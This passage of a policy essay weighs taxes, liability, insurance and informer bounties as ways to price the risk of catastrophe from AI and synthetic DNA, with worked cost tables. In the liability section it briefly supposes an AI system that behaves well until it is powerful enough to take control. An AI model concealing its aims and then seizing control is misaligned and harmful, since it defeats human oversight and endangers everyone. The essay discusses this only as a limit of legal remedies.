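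The averages of 8 per cent and more therefore look much too high. Spending 1 per cent of GDP is easier to defend. Over ten years it would cost each American $8,500, which is worth paying if it lowers the risk from 1 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. On Jones's central assumption about effectiveness, it would achieve less than half of that reduction. But nobody has measured how effective such spending is, and a government would fund the most promising projects first rather than spread its money evenly over good and bad ones.

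### A list of measures and its cost

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether specific measures the American government could take are worth the cost. To protect against pandemics, they recommend better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most threatening virus families, and a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. To reduce the risk of nuclear war, they recommend measures including arms control and taking missiles off hair-trigger alert. For AI, they recommend research on safety and governance. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including up to $10 billion for AI.

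Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's estimates to derive a 1.85 per cent chance per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. They assume that the package would lower this chance by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and is discounted by 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion, still more than the package would cost. With a cut of 0.5 points, which they think more likely, a value of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

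The 0.1 points is a judgement, which Shulman and Thornley defend by imagining a huge number of worlds that all fit what we know about ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their most cautious figures, the package has to do so in about one in 1,600 to cover its cost. Someone who thinks the danger is a tenth as large, and that the package would remove the same fraction of it, would value the benefit at $65 billion and reject the package.

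Even then, parts of the package would still be worth their cost. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. This calculation doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. The AI research is cheap enough that it would pay for itself if it had a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. But a package can be worth its total cost while containing items that aren't worth theirs. The wastewater network accounts for $122 billion of the $320 billion in itemised costs, so it should be assessed separately.

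How much the money reduces the risk matters more here than the value of life. On Jones's central assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume. Both could be right at different scales, because the first few billion dollars can pay for obvious measures that nobody has funded, while a shortage of researchers and good ideas would limit what trillions could achieve. The evidence therefore supports something like the $40 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley propose, about 0.14 per cent of American GDP, much better than it supports Jones's 8 per cent.

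A group of countries could justify spending more than one country alone. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is too expensive for America alone but worthwhile if several countries share the cost. They do not think governments should go much further for the sake of future generations. If the loss of all future people counted as overwhelmingly bad, a tiny reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice today, and voters would not accept that.

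None of this settles who should pay. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research, but he doesn't answer the question.

### The tax bills

A project's tax is easier to calculate once its risk is known. *How large should an extinction bounty be?*, a page about penalties for dangerous AI work on the personal website Extinction Bounties, multiplies 8.2 billion lives by $10 million each and by a range of probabilities. The comparisons below use the company figures from the previous section.

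| Added risk of extinction | Tax bill | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $82 billion | Over three-quarters of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue |
| 1 in 100,000 | $820 billion | Two-thirds of what Anthropic is worth |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.2 trillion | Seven times what Anthropic is worth |
| 1 in 1,000 | $82 trillion | Three years of American GDP |
| 1 in 100 | $820 trillion | 29 years of American GDP |
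| 1 in 10 | $8.2 quadrillion | 290 years of American GDP |

If a project's risk is above about one in 70,000, the tax is more than Anthropic's entire value. At a risk of one in 10,000, an exact corrective tax would be $8.2 trillion, which no company could pay, so it would have the same effect as a ban. The main advantage of a tax over a ban is that it rewards partial improvements, and a tax this large no longer does. A company that cut a project's risk from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would prevent about $74 trillion of expected harm but save nothing, because it could not afford the tax at either level.

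Imperfect enforcement makes the sums even larger. The website starts from the economist Robin Hanson's rule that a fine should equal the expected harm divided by the chance of detection. If regulators caught only half of all secret training runs, the fine for each would have to be twice the expected harm. Extinction Bounties accepts that nobody could credibly impose such amounts, but argues that smaller fines would be enough. A talented researcher with many other career options would not build forbidden AI systems if each day's work risked a $1 million fine. That seems right, but such a fine enforces a ban and doesn't help a company judge which risks are worth taking.

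A ban may also be the wrong result, because the table leaves out the benefits. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If doubling anyone's income always adds the same amount of well-being, they should accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. If the value of extra money falls faster, as Jones thinks plausible for people who already own a lot, the limit is 2 per cent or less. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even these more cautious people should accept 25 per cent, because what matters to them is their total risk of dying, whatever the cause.

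Few people would accept a 25 per cent risk of human extinction, and the calculation leaves out anyone born later. Still, a tax equal to the full harm would be $820 trillion for a 1 per cent risk, and on some of Jones's assumptions it would stop a worthwhile project, as in the running example.

### Which probability?

Experts disagree sharply about which row of the table applies to AI. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analysed 1,321 answers from the survey of AI researchers that Leigh cites. The median was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent, and even without the most extreme tenth of the answers, the range was 0 to 70 per cent.

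Professional forecasters tend to give lower numbers. Hadshar reports the results of a 2022 tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters said one in a million and the experts said 0.02 per cent. If a single project accounted for all of the risk up to 2030, its tax would be $82 billion using the superforecasters' figure and about $16 trillion using the experts'.

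Neither track records nor discussion has settled who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions in 2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Both had underestimated progress in AI, which is some reason to think they also underestimated the danger. In the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and people worried about AI debated the question, most of them for dozens of hours. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

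The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the most recent expert forecasts, collected in May and June 2026, of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert puts the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2 per cent if the technology progresses slowly and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. By 2030, the figures are 0.08 and 1 per cent. Such a catastrophe could fall short of extinction, but that makes little difference to whether anyone could pay for the expected harm, because a 1 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity still amounts to $82 trillion.

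Some of these estimates may partly depend on how the question was asked. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for a percentage, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 per cent. When they asked for odds instead, and gave examples of rare events such as death by lightning, the median was one in 30 million. The first answer implies $1.6 quadrillion of expected harm and the second $2.7 billion. Experts who have thought about the question for years are probably less easily swayed, but nobody knows by how much. Asking AI systems would probably not give a government independent evidence. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models, which gave a median of 10 per cent, and concludes that they were probably reproducing what people had already written.

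A deeper problem with using these surveys to set a tax is that they all estimate the total danger from AI, while the tax depends on the danger that one more project adds. Suppose the total risk is 5 per cent. If it comes equally from 1,000 training runs, each adds a risk of about one in 20,000, and the tax on each is $4.1 trillion. If it comes equally from a million runs, the tax on each is $4.1 billion. But most of the risk probably comes from a few of the most capable systems, and the surveys do little to identify them. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in one survey and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". A tax authority that doesn't know the mechanism cannot tell which activity to tax.

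### How much is a life worth?

Even if people agreed on the probability, the bill could change a lot depending on the value placed on a life. American agencies use different values, but the differences are too small to matter much. Extinction Bounties lists values up to the Department of Transportation's $13.7 million, which would raise the bill from $82 billion to $112 billion.

Applying an American value of life to the whole world matters more. If the United States counted only its own 330 million people, the tax on a one-in-a-million risk would be $3.3 billion, and the company in the running example would pay it and go ahead. If the government counted everyone but valued each life at a world average of, say, $2 million, the tax would be $16.4 billion and the company would stop.

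A lower value for poorer countries reflects what people there would pay for safety out of their own incomes, so it is a reasonable guide to how much a poor country should spend on its own protection. It is a bad guide to what a rich company should owe for endangering those people, who would pay little only because they are poor. There is also a public precedent in the United States for counting harm to foreigners. Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration included harm to other countries in its estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide.

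Discounting can change the answer as much as geography can. Suppose a project creates a one-in-a-million risk of extinction 75 years from now. At Jones's discount rate of about 1 per cent a year, the $82 billion charge falls to $39 billion. At 3 per cent it is $9 billion, and at 7 per cent about $500 million. The company would still profit from the project after paying either of the last two amounts. People will probably be richer in 75 years and willing to pay more for safety, which partly offsets the discounting. But most of the people such a catastrophe would kill have not been born yet, so a government that counted only those alive now would charge even less.

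The last difficulty is that economists derive the $10 million figure from choices about small risks, often around one in 10,000, such as how much extra pay workers want for a dangerous job. The figure implies that each person would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, which is believable. It also implies that each person would pay $1 million to avoid a one-in-ten risk, but most people do not have that much money.

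In Jones's model, each extra dollar spent on protection makes the remaining dollars more valuable. The tax table leaves this out, so its lower rows exaggerate what people could pay to be safe. But those rows may understate what people would demand to accept the danger. Someone who could raise only $50,000 to escape a one-in-ten chance of death might refuse $5 million to accept it, and no sum would compensate most people for certain death. When a company imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it, the amount those people would demand seems the fairer measure. Adding up individual deaths also leaves out whatever is lost when nobody survives to remember the dead or carry on their work.

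Errors in these inputs do more harm when a government is setting a tax than when it is setting a research budget. If it spends $10 billion on safety research because it has overestimated the risk, it wastes at most $10 billion. But if it taxes the project in the running example for a risk of one in a million when the true risk is one in ten million, the company abandons a project that would have left the world $447 billion better off. If it taxes the project for a risk of one in ten million when the true risk is one in 100,000, the company pays $8.2 billion and goes ahead, and the world is $365 billion worse off.

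## What exactly would be taxed?

Every tax needs a tax base, the thing the government taxes. "High technology" cannot serve as one because the phrase has no settled legal meaning, and officials cannot measure existential risk directly. A legislature would have to tax something measurable, such as profit or computing power, and hope that it rises and falls with the risk.

Three invented companies show how much the choice of what to tax matters. A frontier developer, which builds some of the most capable AI models, has revenue of $20 billion a year and loses $2 billion. Its next model adds a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. A retailer makes a profit of $5 billion on revenue of $100 billion, and uses AI to forecast demand and answer customers, which adds negligible risk. A small company that makes synthetic DNA to order has revenue of $10 million and a profit of $1 million. It doesn't check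 whether customers are ordering parts of a dangerous virus, and adds a one-in-100-million risk of extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is $82 billion from the developer, effectively nothing from the retailer, and $820 million from the DNA company, which is 82 times its revenue.

### Matching a tax to a harm

Faivre and Cen break the design of an AI tax into a series of choices. A tax meant to discourage dangerous training might use the computing power used in training as its base. The developer would be the taxpayer, who owes the money, and the cloud company that rents out the machines would be the remitter, who sends it to the government. The instrument would be an excise, a tax on one particular good or activity, and the rate would be a number of dollars per unit of computing. Small training runs would be exempt, and the revenue would pay for protective work.

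For a corrective tax, they want a base that officials can verify from records, that follows the harm or its closest measurable stand-in, and that the taxpayer can still reduce, since otherwise the tax cannot change what anyone does. Where to charge depends on how the harm arises. If it grows with use, as a data centre's demand for electricity does, a charge on users makes sense. If it comes from production and nobody can reverse it, the charge belongs close to production. One of their examples of this second kind is the unrestricted availability of powerful models without safeguards.

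By that reasoning, existential risk calls for a charge on building or releasing dangerous systems. Yet for the risks of large models, including catastrophic and biological ones, Faivre and Cen suggest taxes on excess or windfall profits, which apply only to profits above an ordinary level. These taxes would reach the companies that gain most from large models, but Faivre and Cen accept that the taxes would not put a price on any particular harm or separate good uses from bad ones. They are wary of taxing companies for models above a certain size, because such limits are "brittle" and companies would restructure to stay just below them. A windfall tax could therefore help to pay for protective work, but it would not give companies a reason to build safer models.

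### Profit, revenue and shares

A tax on profits would be easy to administer because large companies already report their profits to the tax authorities. But according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Ramzanali's 34 taxes range from water fees for data centres to a wealth tax, and none is based on how dangerous a system is.

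Taxable profit can even fall as the danger rises. Ramzanali counts "bonus depreciation", which lets companies deduct the cost of equipment early, among the tax rules that help to fund the AI boom. A developer that rushes to fill a data centre with chips therefore reports less taxable profit than one that builds slowly. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9 per cent for Alphabet and 2.4 per cent for Microsoft, compared with an official rate of 21 per cent. Companies can also book profits in low-tax countries, or argue that little of their profit comes from AI. To address the last problem, Faivre and Cen mention making companies put their AI work in a separate subsidiary.

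A tax on revenue would reach companies that lose money. But at 1 per cent it would take $200 million from the frontier developer and $1 billion from the retailer, so it would have to be limited to AI revenue. A company that sells AI as part of a phone or an office package could then choose how much of the price to attribute to AI. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a tax on AI in Congress, would measure AI sales by both revenue and tokens, the units in which companies sell AI text, to stop them from gaming either definition, according to an interview reposted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. Faivre and Cen suggest instead taxing whatever companies market as AI. Many companies want the label enough to accept the tax, but it would miss a developer that trains a dangerous system in secret and markets nothing.

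A tax on company shares also reaches loss-making developers, because investors value shares for the profits they expect later. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* describes a version that would give the public part-ownership of the largest AI companies and a say in how they are run. A company that pays by issuing new shares doesn't need to find the cash, and nobody needs to work out what the shares are worth. But share prices follow expected profit rather than danger, and a company that has already handed over its shares pays nothing extra for its next training run. The public's say in the company might do more good than the money raised, because the new shareholders would include many of the people at risk. However, a government that came to rely on the dividends would have a reason to keep the company growing.

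### Computing power and chips

The best reason to tax computing power is that larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. Engineers measure the computing used to train a model in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position* that large cloud companies record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training. A developer also knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, so a government could collect the tax before the danger exists.

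That link weakens as engineers learn to get the same results with less computation. Irwin and colleagues imagine a model that writes the code for a website. After some improvements, it writes the same code with half as many operations, so a tax on operations falls by half. They are concerned with the economic value of the work, but the same problem arises if the tax is meant to reflect danger, because a model that can help design a virus is just as dangerous if it took less computation to train.

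A tax would also speed up the search for such savings. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, describe how the Chinese developer DeepSeek, short of computing power after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, found more efficient methods and matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. To encourage more of these gains, save energy and help smaller companies compete, they propose making companies trade a limited supply of permits for computing. Under a protection levy, though, such gains would reduce the tax companies owe without making anyone safer.

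A tax on all computing would also fall heavily on ordinary use. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that answering OpenAI's 2.5 billion daily prompts takes about 10^27 operations a year, roughly as many as it takes to train a leading model. A tax on training alone would avoid this, but it would make safety work more expensive, because developers also use training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. If the law exempted safety training, companies would classify as much of their training as they could as safety training.

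Chips are physical goods, which makes them easier to count. Bornstein and Bedi put the price of Nvidia's H100 chip at $30,000 and estimate that OpenAI would need at least 120,000 of them to answer its users. A 10 per cent tax on those chips would raise $360 million. But the buyer would pay the same tax whether a chip trains a dangerous model or recommends products to shoppers, and the tax would not affect how the owner uses the chip after buying it. A developer that rents chips from a cloud company would owe nothing directly, since the cloud company buys them.

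### Training data

Proposals to tax data go back at least 15 years, according to Marquette Today's *Can tax policy help us control artificial intelligence* (2025). Sammet and Wale's *Data Taxation* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adapts the idea to existential risk. Sammet and Wale wanted to slow progress towards AI with general human-level abilities without hurting narrower uses. A flat price per byte of data would not do this. Someone who counted the most common English words on the whole internet would owe a fortune while endangering nobody. They therefore multiply the amount of data by the size of the model:

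Tax = Φ(final) − Φ(initial)

Φ = max(P × D × γ − cap, 0)

P is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts in a model. D is the amount of training data in bytes, γ is a price that depends on the type of data, and the cap is a threshold below which nobody pays. Because of the subtraction, a company that continues training an existing model pays only for what it adds.

In their example, Sammet and Wale set the cap at zero and chose γ so that the tax on ChatGPT would be $1 billion, about 200 times what they thought it cost to train. They counted 175 billion parameters and 45 trillion bytes of text, which makes γ about 1.27 × 10^−16 dollars. At the same rate, the tax on a model that detects skin cancer, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 billion bytes of images, would be 73 cents.

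The 45 trillion bytes show how hard this tax base is to define. The figure describes the raw text that OpenAI collected for GPT-3, an earlier model, before discarding most of it. Faivre and Cen put GPT-3's training data at about 240 billion tokens, or roughly one trillion bytes. If the tax office counted the data after filtering instead of before, the $1 billion bill would fall to a little over $20 million. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, or by trial and error on set tasks, and it isn't obvious how many bytes to count for either.

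Sammet and Wale considered making the tax rise more steeply with size, but preferred a proportional tax because steep rates work only if the government knows at what size the danger begins. Suppose a model needs a certain number of parameters to be dangerous, and the tax at that size is $1 trillion. If somebody then finds a way to build an equally dangerous model with half the parameters, a proportional tax would still be $500 billion, but a steep one might drop to $1 million.

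A company could try to avoid the tax by training in many small steps, each below the cap. Sammet and Wale would prevent this by requiring every model to carry a record of the data already used to train it. They would also make companies keep their chips' activity logs for at least a year and show the logs to inspectors. A commenter suggested that a company could also avoid the tax by training several small models and combining them. It is unclear whether this would work for the most capable systems.

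### The first company and its imitators

Another commenter on *Data Taxation* raised a deeper objection, which also applies to taxing computing power. A carbon tax works because a thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much damage as one. The risks from AI models may not add up this way, because the first company to train a model with a new capability moves the whole field forward, while companies that later build something similar add less risk. Once GPT-5 exists, the commenter argued, a $1 billion tax on a model as powerful as ChatGPT makes no difference to existential risk.

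Suppose the first company adds a risk of one in a million, and nine imitators with models of the same size each add one in 100 million. The expected harm from all ten is $89.4 billion. A flat rate that raised this amount would charge each company $8.9 billion. The first company would pay about a ninth of its expected harm, and each imitator would pay about 11 times its own.

The objection is strongest where the danger comes from the race to build more capable systems, and weaker where it comes from misuse. If a model can help someone make a virus, the danger grows with the number of people who can use such a model, and it depends heavily on the least careful supplier. The tenth company might add more risk than the first if it releases its model without safeguards.

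The commenter suggested a threshold that moves with the most capable models. For instance, a new model with at least 30 per cent as many parameters as the current leader would pay a levy in proportion to how far it exceeded the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give some reason to think that a moving threshold would be easier to administer. About 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP when they wrote, and they forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, few enough for officials to examine each one. If the computing power used to train leading models keeps growing four- or fivefold a year, a model released in about a year and a half with the same training compute as today's leader would fall below that threshold.

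This helps companies far behind the leader, but it still undercharges the leader. If the line is set at 30 per cent of the leading model's size, a company that matches that model pays on the remaining 70 per cent, and a company that builds one twice as large pays on 170 per cent. The company with the larger model therefore owes about 2.4 times as much, although in the example above the company that goes first adds 100 times as much risk as an imitator. Taxing only the amount by which a model exceeds the previous record would address the objection better and give every company a reason to let another go first.

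Both versions still use size as a stand-in for capability. A company that reached a new capability with a small, efficient model might pay nothing. The tax office would also need to know the size of the largest model, which its developer might not have released or even announced.

### Tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage surcharge on tokens when they are sold, so a 10 per cent tax would add 10 cents to a dollar's worth of tokens. They designed it to deal with unemployment and falling tax revenue, not catastrophe.

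Because the developer knows how many tokens a model has used and the government does not, Irwin and colleagues propose an audit in three stages. First, the cloud company that runs the model counts the tokens and reports them, without access to the model's inner workings. If that fails, the developer pays a standard amount based on the average use of that type of model, an approach taken from Norway. If that also fails, outside auditors get access to the process that generates the text, which developers are likely to resist because it could expose trade secrets.

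Only the last of these stages would work today, and Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two are unsolved. Software can divide the same text into tokens in several valid ways, so a developer could report the lowest count. Before answering, many models also write out reasoning that outsiders cannot see. Charging a standard amount requires knowing which model produced the answer, and a developer could secretly substitute another. Where the cloud company and the developer are one business, Irwin and colleagues would give that business the same duties, so it would be checking itself. A company that runs a freely available model on its own machines has no outside record-keeper.

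Even a perfect count of tokens sold would be a poor measure of existential risk. A developer that trained a dangerous model and kept it for internal use would owe nothing, because it would sell no tokens. Brookings' *Future tax policy* argues that token taxes should exempt sales between businesses, so that the tax does not build up at each stage of production, and Irwin and colleagues agree. That exemption suits a tax on consumers, but it would leave token sales to most laboratories and factories untaxed. The tax would also be the same on a million tokens of homework help as on a million tokens of advice on making a virus, if the two sold for the same price.

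### Charging for the danger itself

The formula T = RM, from *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, is meant to tax danger more directly. The tax, T, is an AI system's revenue, R, multiplied by its misalignment, M. To calculate M, researchers would first ask people around the world to propose statements about the future they want and to vote on them. Since nobody could vote on every statement, software would predict the missing votes. Researchers would then forecast the effects of the system's actions, score how well those effects match what people want, and combine the scores of people who disagree into a single number. The paper lists both how to calculate alignment reliably and how to combine people's preferences as open problems.

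A rough estimate of M might still be useful in research, but a tax needs much more precision. An error of 0.01 in M would change the tax on OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue of $105 billion by about $1 billion. The companies' lawyers could challenge the forecasts, the scores and the way of combining them. In one approach the paper sketches, a language model predicts and scores the effects of its own outputs, so a government that used it would be relying on the taxed product to help calculate the tax. The paper also limits its formula to systems short of superintelligence, because the harm from a misaligned superintelligence may tend towards infinity, which no share of revenue could match.

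Safety tests are a cruder measure. Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for systems that do well on public benchmarks, which would give developers a definite target. They warn that companies might learn to pass the tests while barely changing the underlying risk, so officials would have to keep updating the tests. Bornstein and Bedi mention a deposit that the developer gets back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. This avoids estimating probabilities, and small accidents might reveal a careless company before a large one happens. But a company that creates a one-in-a-million risk of extinction could easily get through the period without an accident and recover its deposit, just as a careful company would.

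### What the three companies would pay

The table applies each base to the three companies as if the law covered every company that develops or uses advanced technology. The rates are only for illustration.

| Tax base and rate | Frontier developer | Retailer | DNA company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, 10% | $0 | $500 million | $100,000 |
| Revenue, 1% | $200 million | $1 billion | $100,000 |
| Shares, 1% once | $5 billion | $1 billion | $500,000 |
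| Training computing, $1 million per 10^24 FLOP | $1 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Chips, 10% of purchases | $1 billion | $10 million | $0 |
| Training data, Sammet and Wale's formula | $7.6 billion | $1,270 | $0 |
| Tokens sold to consumers, 10% | $800 million | $0 | $0 |
| Expected harm | $82 billion | $0 | $820 million |

The shares are worth $500 billion, $100 billion and $50 million. The developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on 60 trillion bytes of text, using 10^27 FLOP. It buys $10 billion of chips and sells $8 billion of tokens to consumers. The retailer buys $100 million of chips and trains a forecasting model with 10 million parameters on a trillion bytes of sales records.

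Taxes on profit and revenue take the most from the retailer, which adds no risk. Taxes on training, data and tokens fall on the developer, but even the largest of these bills is less than a tenth of the expected harm. A higher rate could make the tax equal the expected harm from this model, but it would overcharge the developer of a safer model of the same size.

A company that sells synthetic DNA would pay nothing under any of the taxes designed for AI, because it doesn't train models, sell tokens or buy AI chips. A levy on high-technology businesses would therefore need a separate tax base for each technology. For synthetic DNA, a tax on the amount sold would give the company no reason to check its orders. A charge on each unchecked order it ships would give it a reason, because it could avoid the charge by checking.

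AI has no equivalent of the unchecked order. The closest option is probably a charge on the largest training runs, with a higher rate for any run that breaks the previous record and a discount for models that pass independent safety tests. A developer with unusually efficient methods could still avoid the charge, and officials would have to revise the threshold and the tests as the technology changed.

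## Would liability, insurance or direct rules work better?

A tax on large training runs would miss some dangerous systems and overcharge some safe ones, so the case for it depends partly on whether the alternatives are better. The same four tests apply to all: whether the policy takes effect before harm occurs, whether it rewards a company for being safer, how much the government must know, and whether it raises money for protective work.

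### Suing after the harm

Outside pollution, governments rarely use corrective taxes and rely much more on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes. The Harvard law professor Steven Shavell uses oil tankers to explain why. To tax each tanker correctly, a government would have to know how strong its hull is and how much fishing and tourism a spill would damage. A court only has to measure the damage after a spill. A tax on each barrel also gives the owner no reason to train the crew or hire a pilot boat, because the tax is the same either way. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, concludes that the law should make companies pay in full whenever victims sue, and that a tax should cover only the harm for which nobody sues. If victims sue 70 per cent of the time, the tax should be 30 per cent of the expected harm.

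Nobody can sue after an extinction, so by this rule the tax should cover all the expected harm, which is $82 billion in the running example. But a flat tax wouldn't reward precautions, which is the main reason to discount it for models that pass safety tests.

Even for harms far smaller than extinction, the limit on what shareholders can lose makes a company "judgment-proof", or unable to pay for all the harm it does. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million. The company may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only $100 million. In Shavell's model, an accident would do harm L, and spending x on care lowers its probability, p(x). Society wants to minimise x + p(x)L. A company whose assets, y, are smaller than L instead minimises roughly x + p(x)y, so it spends too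 little on care.

Suppose an AI developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $16 trillion disaster, as costly as Covid-19 was to the United States. Safeguards costing $8 billion would halve that chance. They would save society $80 billion in expected harm but the developer only $5 billion, so it would not buy them.

The result changes if the developer has to pay only when it has been negligent. It then buys the safeguards, because doing so frees it from all liability and saves it $10 billion. Shavell shows that a negligence rule generally gives companies with limited assets a stronger reason to take care. But the rule works only if a court can determine what proper care would have been, and there may be no accepted standard for a new kind of AI system.

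### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to charge developers for the risk of catastrophe before one happens, because the courts might not survive it. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that a developer whose system caused a smaller accident should pay for that harm, plus punitive damages for the much larger disaster it had risked. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two obstacles in American law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. Weil would replace negligence with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes, however careful it was.

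Suppose the project in the running example also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a small accident through the same flaw that could cause extinction. To make the developer face the full $82 billion of expected harm, the court would have to award $820 billion after the small accident. A company worth $1 trillion could barely pay that. If the chance of a small accident were only 1 per cent, the award would have to be $8.2 trillion, and the company would again be judgment-proof.

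Weil accepts that the proposal can therefore deter only large disasters associated with smaller, more likely accidents. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control would give no warning. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. To discourage this, Weil would base damages largely on how closely the small harm is linked to the catastrophic risk. A court would then have to estimate that risk, as a tax authority would, but it would at least have a real accident to study.

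Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues against van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Van der Merwe and his co-authors seem to be right about extinction, since liability deters the worst cases least.

### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

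*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other developers should cover the rest in proportion to how risky they are. American insurers already fund a similar system that pays claims when one of them fails.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion causes $3 trillion of damage. It loses everything, and the other developers owe the remaining $2 trillion. A developer that accounts for a quarter of their combined risk owes $500 billion. Each developer therefore has a reason to watch its rivals and share safety tools with them, a reason that an ordinary tax doesn't provide.

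A developer might take less care if it expected others to pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the developer spend everything it has before the others pay anything. But bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety work or let a less careful company buy the developer's technology, so Friedman also considers letting the others lend the developer the money.

Under the scheme, victims could recover up to the value of the whole industry instead of the value of one company. That would help after many disasters, but not after extinction. Friedman would also estimate each developer's riskiness from its computing power, number of parameters and AI revenue. These are poor measures of danger, whether used for this scheme or for a tax.

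### Insurance and payment in advance

Shavell also considers compulsory insurance. If a company has to insure against all the harm it might do, its premium should equal the expected harm, so it pays roughly what it would under a corrective tax. The insurer, rather than the government, estimates the risk. But this works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. Shavell describes an electricity company with $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its operators, the company may train them less, because it no longer stands to lose its own $200 million.

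*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring AI developers to insure against specific catastrophic risks, and forbidding each developer to use an insurer that it alone owns. The developers might then set up a joint insurer, which could employ specialists and coordinate safety research across the industry.

Ordinary insurance underprices the risk of extinction, though, because an insurer can sell a policy for almost nothing if it will never have to pay a claim. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, therefore suggests "apocalypse insurance", in which developers pay everyone they endanger before taking the risk. In the running example, each of the 8.2 billion people alive would receive $10.

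This is a corrective tax with all the revenue going to the public, so it would not fund any protective work. It also raises a problem of consent, because many people would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million risk but some would refuse any sum. No project would go ahead if each of them had a veto, and without one they would be compensated for a risk they had not agreed to.

Soares would let developers borrow against their future success to pay the premiums. That could badly weaken the incentive, because a lender who expects repayment only if the project succeeds is taking the same gamble as the developer. Soares doesn't expect governments to adopt apocalypse insurance, and favours a state-enforced international halt to AI development until people understand the technology better.

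### The windfall clause

Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a company might keep all its profits up to a limit, such as a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above that with all of humanity. The promise costs little today, needs no new law, and doesn't require anyone to estimate a risk.

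A promise to share very large profits also does almost nothing to make AI safer. Suppose a company promises half its annual profits above $1 trillion, and has a 1 per cent chance of making $2 trillion in a year. The promise costs it $5 billion on average. If the company raises the risk of extinction from one in a million to one in 1,000, it can expect to pay about $5 million less, because it would have no profits to share if humanity died out.

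Having to share the gains from AI might make companies a little less eager to pursue them. But the clause is mainly meant to spread those gains if the technology goes well, and by then the protective work will have succeeded or turned out to be unnecessary. Investors may also prefer a rival that has not signed the clause, whereas a tax would apply to both companies.

### Bounties for informers

Liability and windfall clauses take effect too late to prevent extinction, but a fine for starting dangerous work can come earlier if somebody reports it. Extinction Bounties proposes giving the whole fine to the first person who exposes a violation. A secret AI project needs people as well as chips, and any of those people could become rich by reporting it. Laboratories would have to insure against the fines, so their insurers would inspect them closely.

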